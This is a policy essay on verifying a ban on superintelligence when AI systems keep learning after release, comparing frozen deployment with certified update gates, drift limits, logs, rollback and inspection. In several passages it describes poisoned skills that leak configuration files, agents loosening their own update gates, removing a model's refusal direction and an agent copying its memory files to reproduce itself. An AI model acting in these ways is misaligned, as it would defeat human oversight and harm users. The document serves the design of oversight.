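*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a comparison of AI governance regimes, rates the FDA highest in its sample for accountability. It attributes this largely to the devices, most of which are narrow systems with fixed algorithms that reviewers can still assess. The FDA had authorised about 1,450 AI devices by June 2026, but apparently none that used generative AI, the technology behind chatbots. In August, the FDA (2026) was still consulting on how to regulate such devices. It has therefore yet to apply its change plans to a product with anything like the range of a general-purpose assistant.

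These regimes depend much on each product having a narrow purpose. An inspector who knows that Fibresolve exists to diagnose lung disease can choose the right patients, measurements and acceptable error rate. If the manufacturer started selling it to detect heart disease, the change of purpose would be obvious. But a general-purpose assistant can learn chemistry and then network security without leaving its intended use, which is to help with whatever people ask. "Intended use" would become a meaningful limit only if a ban licensed systems for particular jobs.

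Device regulators also accept that some products will fail. They weigh benefits against risks, collect reports of harm and order changes or recalls. A diagnostic program that begins to miss cases can seriously harm individual patients, but the manufacturer can withdraw it and doctors can re-examine the people it cleared. Supporters of a superintelligence ban want one because they think there may be no chance to correct the first failure. A monitoring system that reliably found every violation a month later would be excellent for software that reads lung scans, but it might be worthless for enforcing such a ban.

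Slow changes are easy to miss even in ordinary devices. Afdideh and colleagues note that the FDA's database of adverse events can't capture a gradual decline in accuracy, because a decline is not a reportable event. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* examined 34 radiology devices with change plans and found that the public summaries described neither continuous performance monitoring nor preset levels of drift that would trigger retraining. A gradual rise in capability would be even harder to catch through complaints, because users have no reason to complain about a system that is getting better.

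Aviation rules are closer to a ban in how little failure they tolerate. European rules for large aircraft require any catastrophic failure to be extremely improbable, or about one in a billion per flight hour. By the rule of three, testers would need three billion flight hours without a failure to demonstrate this, or roughly 340,000 years of continuous flying. Engineers instead analyse the design. They work out how each part could fail, add backups and show that no single failure can bring the aircraft down.

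That method only works on a fixed design, so the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance on machine learning covers only models that learn before approval and then stay frozen. A manufacturer can still collect data from flights and train a better model on the ground, but it has to get the change approved before an aircraft uses the new model.

This is the closest precedent for a ban, because the regulator with the least tolerance for failure has so far declined to set terms for learning in use. But a model in aviation typically has one job, such as recognising a runway, and pilots don't expect it to remember them. A ban that followed the same rule would apply it to chatbots and agents, which are already sold partly on their memory.

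## Requiring deployed systems to stay fixed

The simplest remedy is to copy the aviation rule. Above a set level of capability, only fixed systems could run, and any change would create a new system that needs its own certificate. The release test results would then apply to the system for as long as it stayed in service. Companies could still improve their products, but only in steps, as the makers of locked medical algorithms do. If the authority issued certificates once a month, Cursor's coding model would go from more than 1,700 versions a year to twelve.

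### What has to stay fixed

Drafters could choose between three versions of the rule.

| Rule | What it stops | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen weights only | Learning in the weights | Notes, skills and shared memories that keep growing |
| Frozen weights and regular memory wipes | Build-up in memory over months | Whatever the system can learn between wipes |
| No carry-over between sessions | Learning in the weights and in memory | Changes during a long session |

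The weights never changed in the experiments by Liang and colleagues and by Al-Tawaha and colleagues, so freezing only the weights would not have prevented any of the changes in behaviour they measured.

It is less clear how much this rule would limit what AI systems can do. Patel argues in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* that notes can't replace learning in the weights. He imagines a line of students who each try the saxophone once and leave notes for the next. However long the line, none of them would play well on the first try. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* sets out the opposite case, that large contexts, good retrieval and better frozen models may be enough for any practical purpose, just as aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings. Freezing the weights would severely limit how capable deployed systems could become if Patel is right, but would mostly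 change where they store what they learn if he is wrong.

Individual users may choose files anyway because of cost. Chips run a model efficiently when thousands of requests share the same weights, and Patel estimates that one person with a private set of weights might need over 100 times as much computation per answer. Freezing the weights would therefore mainly affect shared models and large organisations.

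Regularly wiping a system's memory limits how far the system can move from its certified state. If memory adds a point a week to its capability score and the operator wipes it every four weeks, the system never gets more than about four points above its certified score. Testers could check this before release by letting the system learn for four weeks, but they can't run a trial as long as an open-ended deployment. Wiping does little about sudden changes. The agents that Liang and colleagues tested stopped checking risky actions after reading a single note. Wiping would work better against the slow decline in safety that Al-Tawaha and colleagues found as memories filled up.

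A memory wipe also has to cover every copy at once. If two agents share what they learn, and the operator wipes one on Mondays and the other on Thursdays, each can refill its memory from the other. A user could also save a library of skills before the wipe and reload it afterwards. Drafters might want to exempt harmless preferences, such as a nut allergy, but a note that the user dislikes confirmation requests also looks like a preference, and it could lead the agent to act without asking.

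Only the rule against any carry-over gives people a frozen model, and even then the system can change during a session. Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that current language models can already lose ability over a long session, and that their safeguards can weaken enough for users to get around them. Sun and colleagues found that agents became safer after some routine tasks. In both cases, testing a fresh session does not reliably predict how the system will behave by the fortieth turn. The rule would need a maximum session length, because otherwise an operator could keep one session open for a year while the system summarised its own history. Evaluators would then have to test sessions of that maximum length.

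Agents can also leave lessons in the files they work on. A coding agent might add a comment to a program explaining how to avoid an error, and a fresh copy of the agent would read it the next day. The comment is outside the agent's memory but has the same effect as a stored memory, and a law could hardly forbid agents to read the files they are supposed to edit.

### Checking the weights

Inspectors can check weights with a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters calculated from a file. The same file always produces the same string, and changing even one weight out of 10^11 produces a completely different one. The authority would record the hash of the copy it certified. Later, an inspector would calculate the hash of the weights on the operator's chips and compare the two, without taking a copy of the weights. With such a record, Facchini could have determined whether OpenAI had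 changed GPT-4.1 itself or only how it delivered the model.

A matching hash shows that the file an inspector checked is identical to the certified one, but not that it is the model answering users, because an operator could keep the certified copy for inspections and run another. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) considers a rule that would let chips run only approved models, which would require the chips to prove which model they were running. That is difficult while AI hardware and software are proprietary. The closest precedent is digital rights management, the technology that restricts copying of films and music, and it has a poor record. Inspectors could still catch a swapped model by rerunning logged questions on the certified weights and comparing the answers.

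The hash covers only the files that the inspector includes. An operator could leave the certified weights unchanged and train a small separate file of extra weights that alters the model's output. The main file would still match. It would also match if the system had accumulated a year of notes or been given new tools or different instructions. Nor does a match rule out a dangerous ability that evaluators missed in the certified copy.

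Companies often store a model's weights with fewer digits to make it cheaper to run. This causes a hash mismatch, even though the model's answers may hardly change. Comparing hashes can't distinguish this from six months of learning, so the authority would have to certify each format separately.

Scher suggests that a list of approved models is safer than a list of forbidden ones, because it is hard to show that a model lacks dangerous abilities. Scher wants to stop AI systems from carrying out banned research, but the same list could enforce a freeze if each entry were a hash. The list would work only on chips that the authority monitors, so it would miss a model downloaded to a home computer.

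### Reading the memory

Memory stores are easier to read than weights, but they are harder to judge than they look. *Routed Continual Learning* (2026) gives the instructions one system uses to turn its work into memories. After a successful task, the model writes up to three items, each with a title, a description of when to use it, and one to three sentences of advice. It must leave out names, identifiers and other task-specific details.

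Leaving out these details protects privacy, but it also removes the situation that the advice came from. An inspector who read "complete routine changes without asking" would have no way to tell whether the original change was to a to-do list or a payment system. Many of the harmful notes in Liang and colleagues' experiments had this form. An agent that completed 50 tasks a day could also write 4,500 notes a month, so software would have to do most of the reading.

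Scher proposes that an AI review computer code and report only possible violations to inspectors, which would keep the rest of the code private. An authority could review memories the same way, but it would still have to establish that the review happened every time and that nobody could trick the reviewer.

A rule against all carry-over is simpler to check because the memory should be empty. An inspector could mention an invented fact in one session and ask about it in the next. A correct answer would show that the operator had broken the rule, although a wrong answer wouldn't prove compliance. Inspectors could also search the software for any procedure that saves experience. Scher mentions a cryptographically signed record of an organisation's code, which would make it harder to remove such a procedure before an inspection and restore it later.

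### Stopping the methods earlier

MIRI's draft agreement, by Scher and colleagues, could keep some forms of continual learning out of deployed systems. The technical body would maintain a whitelist of AI techniques, and any training run above the draft's monitoring limit could use only those. Inspectors would check the training code before the run began. A new method of updating weights from live use would therefore be unlawful at that scale until the body approved it, even if nobody had shown it to be dangerous.

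But continual learning doesn't always need a new technique. Cursor's cycle uses reinforcement learning, which would probably be on any whitelist, and repeats it every few hours. To stop this, the whitelist would have to specify how developers could use a technique, for example by ruling out training on data from live users. Smaller runs don't have to follow the whitelist, so a system that learned a little each day could avoid it if each day counted separately.

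The draft also restricts research that would greatly increase the capability of general-purpose systems or reduce the computation needed to build them. A method that let a model learn any job without forgetting the last one would probably fall under this restriction. The technical body would classify such work as controlled, meaning that governments monitor it, or prohibited, meaning that nobody could fund, teach or publish it.

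Scher's 2026 paper lists 28 ways to verify research limits, including permanent auditors like those at American nuclear plants and rewards for whistleblowers. The most useful one for a whitelist is reviewing training code on monitored chips for unfamiliar methods. A secret group might invent a method on a few chips of its own, but it would want a large data centre to apply the method at scale, and inspectors could discover the method there.

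The invention itself would be hard to detect. Scher cites an estimate that about half of the new methods behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took less computing power to develop than eight H100 chips provide. MIRI's draft lets people keep up to sixteen H100s without monitoring. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so covert researchers would often need more chips eventually. Continual learning may be an exception, because a researcher can add it to a powerful model already available to download.

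Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem, especially if AI systems learn to do the research themselves, because fewer people could then report a violation. Still, most companies and researchers obey the law. Scher informally guesses that a ban would reduce frontier AI research to between 1% and 10% of its previous level.

### What a freeze would cost

Systems that keep learning after release can be very valuable. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) studied software that predicts when machines at the engineering company Bosch will need maintenance. Over five years, the software had to cover 25 product configurations, and the factories produced too much sensor data to keep it all and retrain from scratch. Continual learning reduced cost-related measures by more than 40% compared with the alternatives, which included ordinary fine-tuning and a separate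 model for each configuration.

A frozen general-purpose assistant would also become outdated. CodeBot, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's imaginary coding assistant, could solve much of this problem by reading a new programming library's manual at the start of each session, though this would take extra computation. It would be harder to replace what CodeBot would have learned from a hundred small corrections by a team whose habits no manual describes.

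Repairs would take longer too. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* suggests that developers could quickly retrain a learning system when they saw it handle a new situation badly. Under a freeze, the correction would have to wait for a certificate. The law could let developers return immediately to any version that was still certified, so OpenAI could still have withdrawn the GPT-4o update that flattered users as quickly as it did. A shorter test for small repairs would be riskier, because even a narrow correction can change unrelated abilities.

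Freezing only the weights would encourage developers to put more learning into ordinary files. That may be an improvement, because people can read, filter and delete text far more easily than weights. *Angles of attack for continual learning safety* argues that methods which make text-based learning more attractive would be valuable. But files are also easy to copy. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* warns that an agent could reproduce itself by copying its memory and personality files, without stealing any weights.

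A freeze could also miss systems that a developer uses internally. AI Impacts' *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance* criticises policies that assume most of the harm from AI comes after deployment. A company could let a powerful model keep learning on its own research projects and release a tested snapshot every month. Each product would comply, while the company's most capable system kept learning. The freeze would therefore have to cover systems that only the developer's staff use.

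In return, requiring deployed systems to stay fixed would remove one reason to rush releases. Patel expects that if models learn mainly from being used, companies will feel pressure to release their strongest ones earlier, because every month of delay gives competitors a month of experience. He notes that Anthropic used its Mythos model internally from February 2026 but didn't release it to the public until June. If systems were fixed, a company that waited four months to run more tests would lose sales, but its competitors' models wouldn't be learning automatically from use in the meantime.

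Patel opposes writing pre-release safety checks into law now, because nobody knows what the technology will look like even in a year. If governments want evaluations, he would prefer monthly or quarterly inspections. His objection is strong against a law that relies on one test and lets systems keep learning. It is weaker against a freeze, which would require the released system to stay as it was when tested, though drafters would still need a way to revise the rule.

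The limits on research are harder to defend. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but argue that better algorithms would otherwise undo any limit on computation. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed about sevenfold, a gain equal to roughly two years of normal progress. Nora Belrose argued in *AI pause will likely backfire* that enforcing a ban would greatly increase the risk of permanent tyranny. Scher also warns that governments could misuse the verification methods for political repression. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, because it could leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence.

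A complete ban on continual learning research would also block some of the work needed to make such learning safe. Pacchiardi and colleagues want evaluators to study how today's learning systems change, and developers to use that evidence to design systems that are easier to evaluate. The draft's "controlled" category could allow this research under supervision, and a freeze on deployed systems doesn't require banning it.

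Exemptions would remove much of the remaining burden. MIRI's draft permits and encourages research on specific applications, such as drug discovery, climate modelling and robots for particular tasks, provided it doesn't advance general cognitive abilities. Bosch's maintenance software should easily qualify. A hospital assistant built on a general-purpose model is a harder case, because it may have broad abilities even though its job is narrow.

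An exempt system can also improve until it no longer qualifies for its exemption. Suppose the law requires systems to stop learning at 60 points on a scale where the ban's threshold is 100. A system that starts at 50 and gains a point a week would have to stop after ten weeks, and only another test would show that it had reached 60. If that test came a month late, the system would be at about 64, still far below the ban's threshold.

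## Allowing learning within certified limits

The other remedy lets a deployed system keep learning, but only within limits that an authority has certified. The authority would approve the starting state, the update rule and a procedure for testing each change before it reaches users. No authority appears to certify general-purpose AI this way yet. Researchers have tried many parts of this approach separately, mostly on small models or on agents whose weights stay fixed.

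### What the certificate would cover

An ordinary certificate covers one state. A certificate for a learning system would have to cover every later state that goes into use. If C(z) is the capability of a system in state z, the certificate claims that

C(z) ≤ W for every state z that the operator puts into use

where W is a working limit set some way below the ban's limit, L.

The certificate would have to specify the starting snapshot, the code of the update rule, the inputs the system may learn from, the largest change allowed in one update and in total, and the tests each update must pass. A predetermined change plan for a medical device is similar, except that the manufacturer lists the changes in advance. Under this kind of certificate, the developer of CodeBot, the imaginary coding assistant, would only have to show that no update goes into use if it takes CodeBot past W.

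The system must not be able to change its own tests. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) keeps the evaluator, the test data and the record of past tests in a protected layer that updates can't rewrite. Changing that layer requires a fresh justification, because approval under the old tests doesn't cover new ones. If an agent can loosen or delete its gate (the check that admits or blocks updates), the gate is just "another object of optimization", as *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) puts it.

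### One update from proposal to rollback

Suppose CodeBot scores 60 points on a scale where the ban's limit is 100, and its certificate sets W at 66. A single update would go like this:

1. CodeBot's software turns the day's work into a proposed update, such as a new skill file or a small change to the weights.
2. The operator applies the update to a copy and switches off the copy's learning.
3. Testing software measures the copy's abilities and refusals and compares them with the certified snapshot.
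4. If the copy is within the limits, the operator puts the update into use. Otherwise CodeBot stays as it is, and the developer may repair the update and try again.
5. The operator logs the update, its source and the test results, and saves a snapshot.
6. A monitor watches the updated system. If it raises an alarm, the operator restores an earlier snapshot.

In *Safe Personal RSI* (2026), the Kicker Research Team tried most of this cycle on a personal health assistant. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, but here only the assistant's written instructions could change. The team proposed two deliberately risky edits to those instructions. One pushed the assistant to clear the inbox, share requested details and stop asking questions. The team tested each edit on emails containing traps, such as a demand to forward private medical information to an outside company.

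Across three models, the procedure rejected 20 of 21 attempts to adopt the edits. When the team adopted them without testing, one model, Qwen3-14B, committed violations in 39 and 55 of 140 attack runs, up from 21 with its original instructions. But because the edits were meant to be risky, the experiment doesn't show how many ordinary updates the procedure would let through. In a separate test, a repaired edit cut another model's violations from 9 in 84 runs to none, and a simple handwritten rule about who can authorise what did equally well. The team says the procedure gives no statistical guarantee of safety. The procedure tested for misbehaviour, so a ban would also need capability tests.

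### Measuring from the certified snapshot

Suppose the rule let each update raise the capability score by up to 1% over the previous version. After 100 updates, CodeBot's score could rise from 60 points to 162, about 2.7 times the original (1.01^100). It would pass the ban's limit at the 52nd update, after about 11 days at Cursor's pace of one update every five hours, even though every update complied with the rule. If the rule instead capped the score at 10% above the certified snapshot's, the tenth 1% update would break it, because 1.01^10 is about 1.105.

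*Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) simulated the same problem in reverse. A hypothetical manufacturer submitted updates that alternated between two measures of accuracy, each losing 2.5 percentage points on one and gaining 1.25 on the other, so every two successive updates made the product 1.25 points worse on both. A policy that compared each update only with the last approved version let this continue until the product was clearly worse than the original. Policies that compared each update with every earlier approved version limited the decline.

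Comparing updates only with the original version can instead allow the product to lose later improvements. In another simulation, the product improved for a while, then alternated between getting worse and getting better. The policy that used the original as its reference approved large declines because the result was still about as good as the original. A ban could therefore require developers to compare capability with the certified snapshot, and to compare refusals and other safe behaviour with every version approved so far.

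The snapshot's score can also rise with each renewal. If the authority issued a new certificate every year and allowed 10% growth each time, ten renewals would multiply the score by 2.6. W therefore needs a fixed maximum based on L, however many times the authority renews the certificate.

### Errors over hundreds of tests

A gate will sometimes pass an update that it should have blocked. If the chance of this is 5% for each bad update, and a system proposes 100 of them, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.95^100, or 99.4%. Wu and colleagues give the whole series of tests a single error budget. With a budget of 5%, test number k may have an error rate of

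5% / (k × (k + 1))

This is 2.5% for the first test, 0.83% for the second and 0.045% for the tenth. The total never exceeds 5%, however long the series.

The gate accepts an update only if fresh evidence shows that it is an improvement. In one experiment, software adjusted the settings of a numerical solver over 2,000 runs of 40 rounds. With only a quick screening test, 76.5% of runs adopted at least one change that brought no improvement. With the full method, no runs did, but it needed 8.9 times as many evaluations. Separate tests at the ordinary 5% level did just as well with slightly fewer evaluations. This experiment therefore supports careful testing more than it supports the lifetime budget.

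The budget also makes the gate reject more good updates over time. In Wu and colleagues' calculations, a test at the 5% level would accept one type of useful update 29% of the time, but a test at the level allowed for the tenth test would accept it less than 5% of the time. At Cursor's pace, the last test of the first year would have an error allowance of about one in 61 million. A ban's gate would be easier to run, because it only has to establish that the updated system stays below W, not that the update helps. A system far below W could show this with relatively few trials. A system close to W would more or less stop learning, which would be the intended effect of the law.

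Changing conditions complicate these calculations. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out that earlier methods for controlling the error rate work only if the data's distribution does not change. People will change how they use an assistant, partly because of what it has learned.

Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, is more pessimistic about gates that classify updates as safe or unsafe from their measurable features. Safe and unsafe updates usually have overlapping features, so a gate strict enough to keep the total risk low must also reject nearly all the safe ones. In one example, a gate whose error allowance totals 1 across a million updates can accept at most about 87 safe updates. A gate that could prove updates safe would accept about 500,000.

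Scrivens's proposed proof works by calculating a safe radius:

safe radius = safety margin / fastest possible rate of change

Suppose CodeBot is 6 points below W, and its score can change by at most 2 points for each unit its weights move. Then any update that moves the weights by less than 3 units keeps it below W. Scrivens tested the idea on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, changing only 147,456 added weights. The gate accepted 35% of the good updates and none of the bad ones, but this result assumes that the estimated rates of change were right. Scrivens could calculate a firm bound only for 17,408 weights or fewer. Nobody appears to have such a bound for the general capability of a large model, so a ban cannot yet rely on this kind of proof.

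### Drift limits and update logs

In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's article, Fazl Barez suggests four responses to continual learning: drift limits, update logs, separation between stable and learning components, and continuous certification. A drift limit would keep a deployed model within some measurable distance of its tested state and trigger a new evaluation if the model moved further.

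*FAER* (2026) used a limit like this while training a language model, setting in advance how far the model's prediction error on a set of human-written maths solutions could rise. All three trial runs exceeded the limit and stopped by the 32nd training step. But the model was learning from model-written solutions, so it might have been picking up a different style rather than getting worse at maths, and *FAER* couldn't determine which. A ban would have the same difficulty, because a measure of distance doesn't show whether a system has become more capable, less capable or merely different.

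Drift limits seem to work better when exceeding them triggers an immediate response than when inspectors check on a schedule. *Amortizing Exact Orthogonality* (2026) compares the two approaches for a mathematical property of the small sets of weights that developers add during fine-tuning. A change in the training settings raised the largest drift on one task from 0.208 to 0.372 when corrections came at fixed intervals, but had no effect on it when the drift itself triggered corrections. But the trigger requires a measurement at every step, which takes little work for one mathematical quantity and a lot for a battery of capability tests.

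Measurement noise can also hide small changes. *Counting Moves, Weighing Voices* (2026) describes an alarm for changes in how a panel of language models makes mistakes. When a fifth of the data came from after a change, the drift score was 0.074, more than twice the noise level of 0.033. When only a tenth did, the score was 0.036, too close to the noise level to tell apart from noise.

Update logs help people investigate and undo changes. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) recommends recording each accepted update's source, the evidence for it, who verified it, any change in permissions, and everything that later came to depend on it. The record of dependencies matters most for a rollback. Chen and colleagues cite a study of attacks in which poisoned records led an agent to write a harmful skill. Even after the records were deleted, 80% of the attacks still worked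 because the skill remained.

Kicker's researchers had a milder version of this problem when they deleted an itinerary from the assistant's memory. An entry reappeared after 11 minutes of inactivity because the software could still extract it from the original conversation. A snapshot therefore has to include the memory and the material it came from, as well as the weights.

### Fixed parts and contractive rules

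Barez's third suggestion is to put safety behaviour in stable components and let only other components learn. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) describes a language-model agent built roughly this way. The main model is frozen. A small adapter learns which of a fixed set of strategy instructions to use, and a separate layer holds the prompts, tools and memory, where every change gets a version number. The software records each decision to accept, hold or reject a change, and the share of the error budget the decision used.

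The system solved 34 of 52 software-repair tasks with one GPT model, compared with 29 for a control version. But Sengupta did the live runs without the gate for changes to prompts and tools because it took too long, so the experiment doesn't test the part a regulator would care about most.

Separation keeps the fixed part intact, but new notes and skills can still change how the whole system behaves. The effects of safety training can also disappear if they are stored in weights that keep learning. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), researchers trained a model to be safer, then fine-tuned it on 400 conversations. The added safety disappeared even when all the conversations were harmless.

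The contractive update rules that Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest bring different states closer together by at least a fixed proportion at each update. If two copies in states z₁ and z₂ have the same experience, then

distance between new states ≤ k × distance between old states, with k less than 1

If k is 0.9, 50 shared updates reduce any difference between the copies to about 0.5% of its original size. Copies with different experiences still move apart, but if the difference in experience adds at most 1 point to the gap at each update, the gap can never exceed 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10 points. A test of one copy would then be useful evidence about the others.

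A contractive rule also makes the system forget, because the influence of any single lesson shrinks at the same rate. After 50 more updates, at most about 0.5% of that influence remains unless new experience reinforces the lesson. Such a rule would suit an assistant that follows a team's current habits better than one that builds up expertise over years. Contraction also doesn't make the end state safe, because every copy could converge on the same forbidden ability.

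Some theory supports the idea. Sengupta cites a 2020 theorem by Perdomo and colleagues that a model repeatedly retrained on data it has influenced will settle at a stable point if the influence is weak enough. The theorem assumes a much simpler mathematical problem than training a neural network, and Sengupta leaves open whether such guarantees hold for agents that improve themselves.

### Gates for skills, and circuit-breakers

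*Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test of a gate for agents' skills. The agents alternated between malicious and ordinary tasks and wrote skills based on what they had done. In one example, a user asks an agent to set up a script that sends private configuration files to an outside address, and to save this as the standard method. Much later, someone asks for the standard setup and gets one that also leaks private configuration files. Mao and colleagues cleared everything except the skill library before a final session of ordinary tasks, so any new harm had to come from the skills. All 21 combinations of agent and learning method produced unsafe skills, and 15 caused harm in the final session.

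Their gate, SafeEvolve, checks each skill twice. When an agent writes a skill, one model looks for unsafe passages and a second model, which can't add text, deletes or narrows them. When the agent later searches for a skill, the software ranks the candidates by usefulness minus risk and retires skills that have led to harm. A variant called SafeEvolve-UP accepts a repair only if the skill still works on harmless tasks. The figures below are percentages of tasks in the final session, averaged over two learning methods on one agent.

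| Safeguard | Retrieved an unsafe skill | Caused harm | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.3 | 21.3 | 53.3 |
| SafeEvolve | 8.7 | 4.0 | 40.7 |
| SafeEvolve-UP | 11.3 | 5.3 | 52.0 |
| SecureClaw, a rule-based security tool | 24.7 | 4.7 | 60.0 |

SafeEvolve reduced harm by four-fifths but also made the agent less useful. SecureClaw, an existing safeguard, reduced harm almost as much and made the agent more useful, although the agent still retrieved many unsafe skills. None of the safeguards did much to stop the agent from following openly malicious requests during the learning phase, and it still carried out about two-thirds of them.

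A gate that tests skills one at a time can also miss harm that depends on the situation. Zhao and colleagues found that stored experience that was harmless by itself could still lead an agent to act unsafely in a sensitive setting, such as when it applied a lesson about lighting things inside a home. A capability gate would similarly miss the danger if two skills were each unremarkable but together let an agent break into a network, so it would have to test the whole library after each addition.

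Strict gates can stop a system from learning altogether. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) describes a simulated pushing task in which a cautious gate accepted no updates and a less cautious one accepted 31.6%. In separate runs, adopting every update produced better learning than either gate. Companies would therefore have a commercial reason to push for loose gates.

Pacchiardi and colleagues use the term "gated adaptation" for a different limit, which stops a system from accumulating experience beyond the point where evaluators can reliably predict its behaviour. They also propose circuit-breakers, which pause or reverse learning when a monitor can no longer predict where the system is heading. *SafeHarness* (2026) includes a circuit-breaker for attacks on agents. After a confirmed attack, the software restores the last checkpoint and removes some of the agent's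 tools, starting with destructive ones. After repeated attacks, the agent can be limited to reading files. It regains its tools one level at a time after, for example, five safe actions in a row. That is reasonable after an ordinary attack, but under a ban, a dangerous system might easily take five safe actions.

### Checking that refusals survive

Barez hopes that inspectors will eventually be able to look inside a model as it learns and check that its safeguards are still intact. If researchers knew which 50 features of a network produced its refusals, software could check those features after every batch of updates instead of trying thousands of prompts. It might also find damage before the model's behaviour changed.

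Some of the groundwork exists. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes how Arditi and colleagues found that a single direction (one pattern of activity inside the network) controlled refusal in 13 open models. Removing it almost eliminated refusals of harmful requests. Other researchers have since found several such directions, or more scattered patterns. *Anchoring Refusal Direction* (2025) identifies movement of the refusal direction during fine-tuning as a main cause of lost safety, and reports that holding the direction in place reduced the loss.

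But the mechanism can also change while a model is becoming safer. *SafeEvo* (2026) tracked the parts of a Llama model responsible for refusal during safety training and found that their make-up changed gradually from one checkpoint to the next. An inspector who compared each version with the original map of those parts could raise a false alarm about a model that was improving. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) uses a better check, testing whether the original refusal direction still works when researchers activate it. It did after all but one of the training methods they tried.

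All this work concerns refusals, which is the larger limitation for a ban. Nobody has identified a set of features that would show a model had become superintelligent. Interpretability could reveal that an agent was becoming more willing to act without permission, but it can't yet replace tests of what the agent can do.

### Testing a million instances

If a million users each have a system that learns separately every day, and each system needs 300 trials a day, testing them all would take 300 million trials a day. At one cent per trial, this would cost $3 million a day, or $3 for each user. Realistic trials for agents can take hours and cost far more. Passing all 300 trials would show only that a system's failure rate was below about 1%. Pacchiardi and colleagues consider it infeasible to test such systems after every step.

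Random sampling is good at finding common problems. If 1% of the instances had crossed a limit, a sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. But if only one of a million instances had crossed, inspectors would have to test 950,000 for the same chance of finding it. To catch such rare cases, they would do better to choose the instances that had drifted furthest, used the most computation for learning or received the most unusual inputs.

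Shared updates are far easier to test. If everyone's system changes together once a day, the operator needs to test only one candidate and could run 300,000 trials instead of 300. But a mistake then reaches every user, as OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update did, and a shared system learns from everyone's work. A sensible compromise might be to keep personal facts in separate memories and test new skills and weights together before releasing them to everyone. The separate memories would still need some testing.

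Testing personal systems also raises privacy problems. To test a health assistant as its owner uses it, someone has to run it with its stored memories of the owner loaded, and its answers might reveal a diagnosis. Chen and colleagues argue that a system can violate a person's privacy before anything leaks, by using information for a purpose the person never agreed to. Inspection could be such a purpose. The operator could run the tests automatically and send the authority only the scores, but the authority would then have to trust the operator's software.

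Testing a copy with its learning switched off, then deleting the copy, mostly prevents a system from learning to pass the tests. But each decision to accept or reject an update still reveals some information, so a developer who adjusts and resubmits an update after every rejection gradually learns what will pass. Repeated attempts also make errors more likely. If a test wrongly passes a bad update 5% of the time, an update that gets 20 independent attempts has a 64% chance of passing at least once. Wu and colleagues therefore count failed and interrupted attempts against the budget and collect new evidence for each test.

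### Rollback, margins and the power to stop

Rollback is very useful while a system is still below the ban's limit, but after a crossing it may come too late, because it can't undo what the system has already done. As the survey of physical AI points out, no rollback can repair an object that a robot has crushed. A system that was superintelligent for a day might have copied its files elsewhere, found a weakness in a network or persuaded someone to help it. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (2026) recommends separate controls over what a system learns, what it has permission to do and which consequential actions it can take (for example, by limiting its spending). These controls could reduce the damage from a crossing that the gate missed.

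A system restored from an old snapshot could cross the limit again a few weeks later if it has the same update rule and similar users. An alarm should therefore suspend the certificate for the update rule until the developer has explained what happened. The operator would also have to secure or destroy the snapshots saved after the crossing, since anyone who loaded one would have the forbidden system.

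The safety margin could be smaller than for a system that learns freely between inspections. The learner that gained a point a week needed a buffer of 17 points because it kept changing for months before anyone tested it. If every update has to pass a test first, untested learning never reaches users. But the copy under test might itself be over the limit, and a ban on developing superintelligence would forbid making it. The margin therefore has to satisfy

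margin ≥ largest gain from one update + measurement error + ability the testers failed to bring out

If one update can add at most 5 points, the tests are accurate to within 4, and better prompts might bring out another 12, the margin is 21 and W can be no higher than 79. The limit on what one update can add depends on the update rule, so the authority can't rely on the gate alone. The allowance for better prompts is the least certain of the three.

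Pacchiardi and colleagues acknowledge that their proposals are voluntary, and that market and reputational pressure may persuade only some developers to adopt them. An operator loses money when it stops its product from learning, so others should also have the power to stop it. The safest arrangement would let the automatic monitor, the operator or the authority stop the learning, but only the authority restart it. Permission to learn could also expire every few days, stopping the learning automatically unless the operator had submitted new test results.

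The operator could stop the learning without stopping the service by returning to the certified snapshot and continuing to answer users. A false alarm would then be much less disruptive than if the operator had to switch off the chips, as MIRI's draft sometimes requires. The authority could also check in advance that the system can still be corrected. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* proposes a test in which an agent must show that it can accept a new constraint, or unlearn a behaviour, within a fixed number of examples.

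All of this depends on someone other than the user controlling the update rule, the gate and the snapshots. A company that hosts a system can control these and let inspectors check. People who run a learning system on their own computers can remove the gate, so an authority could realistically certify learning only in hosted systems.
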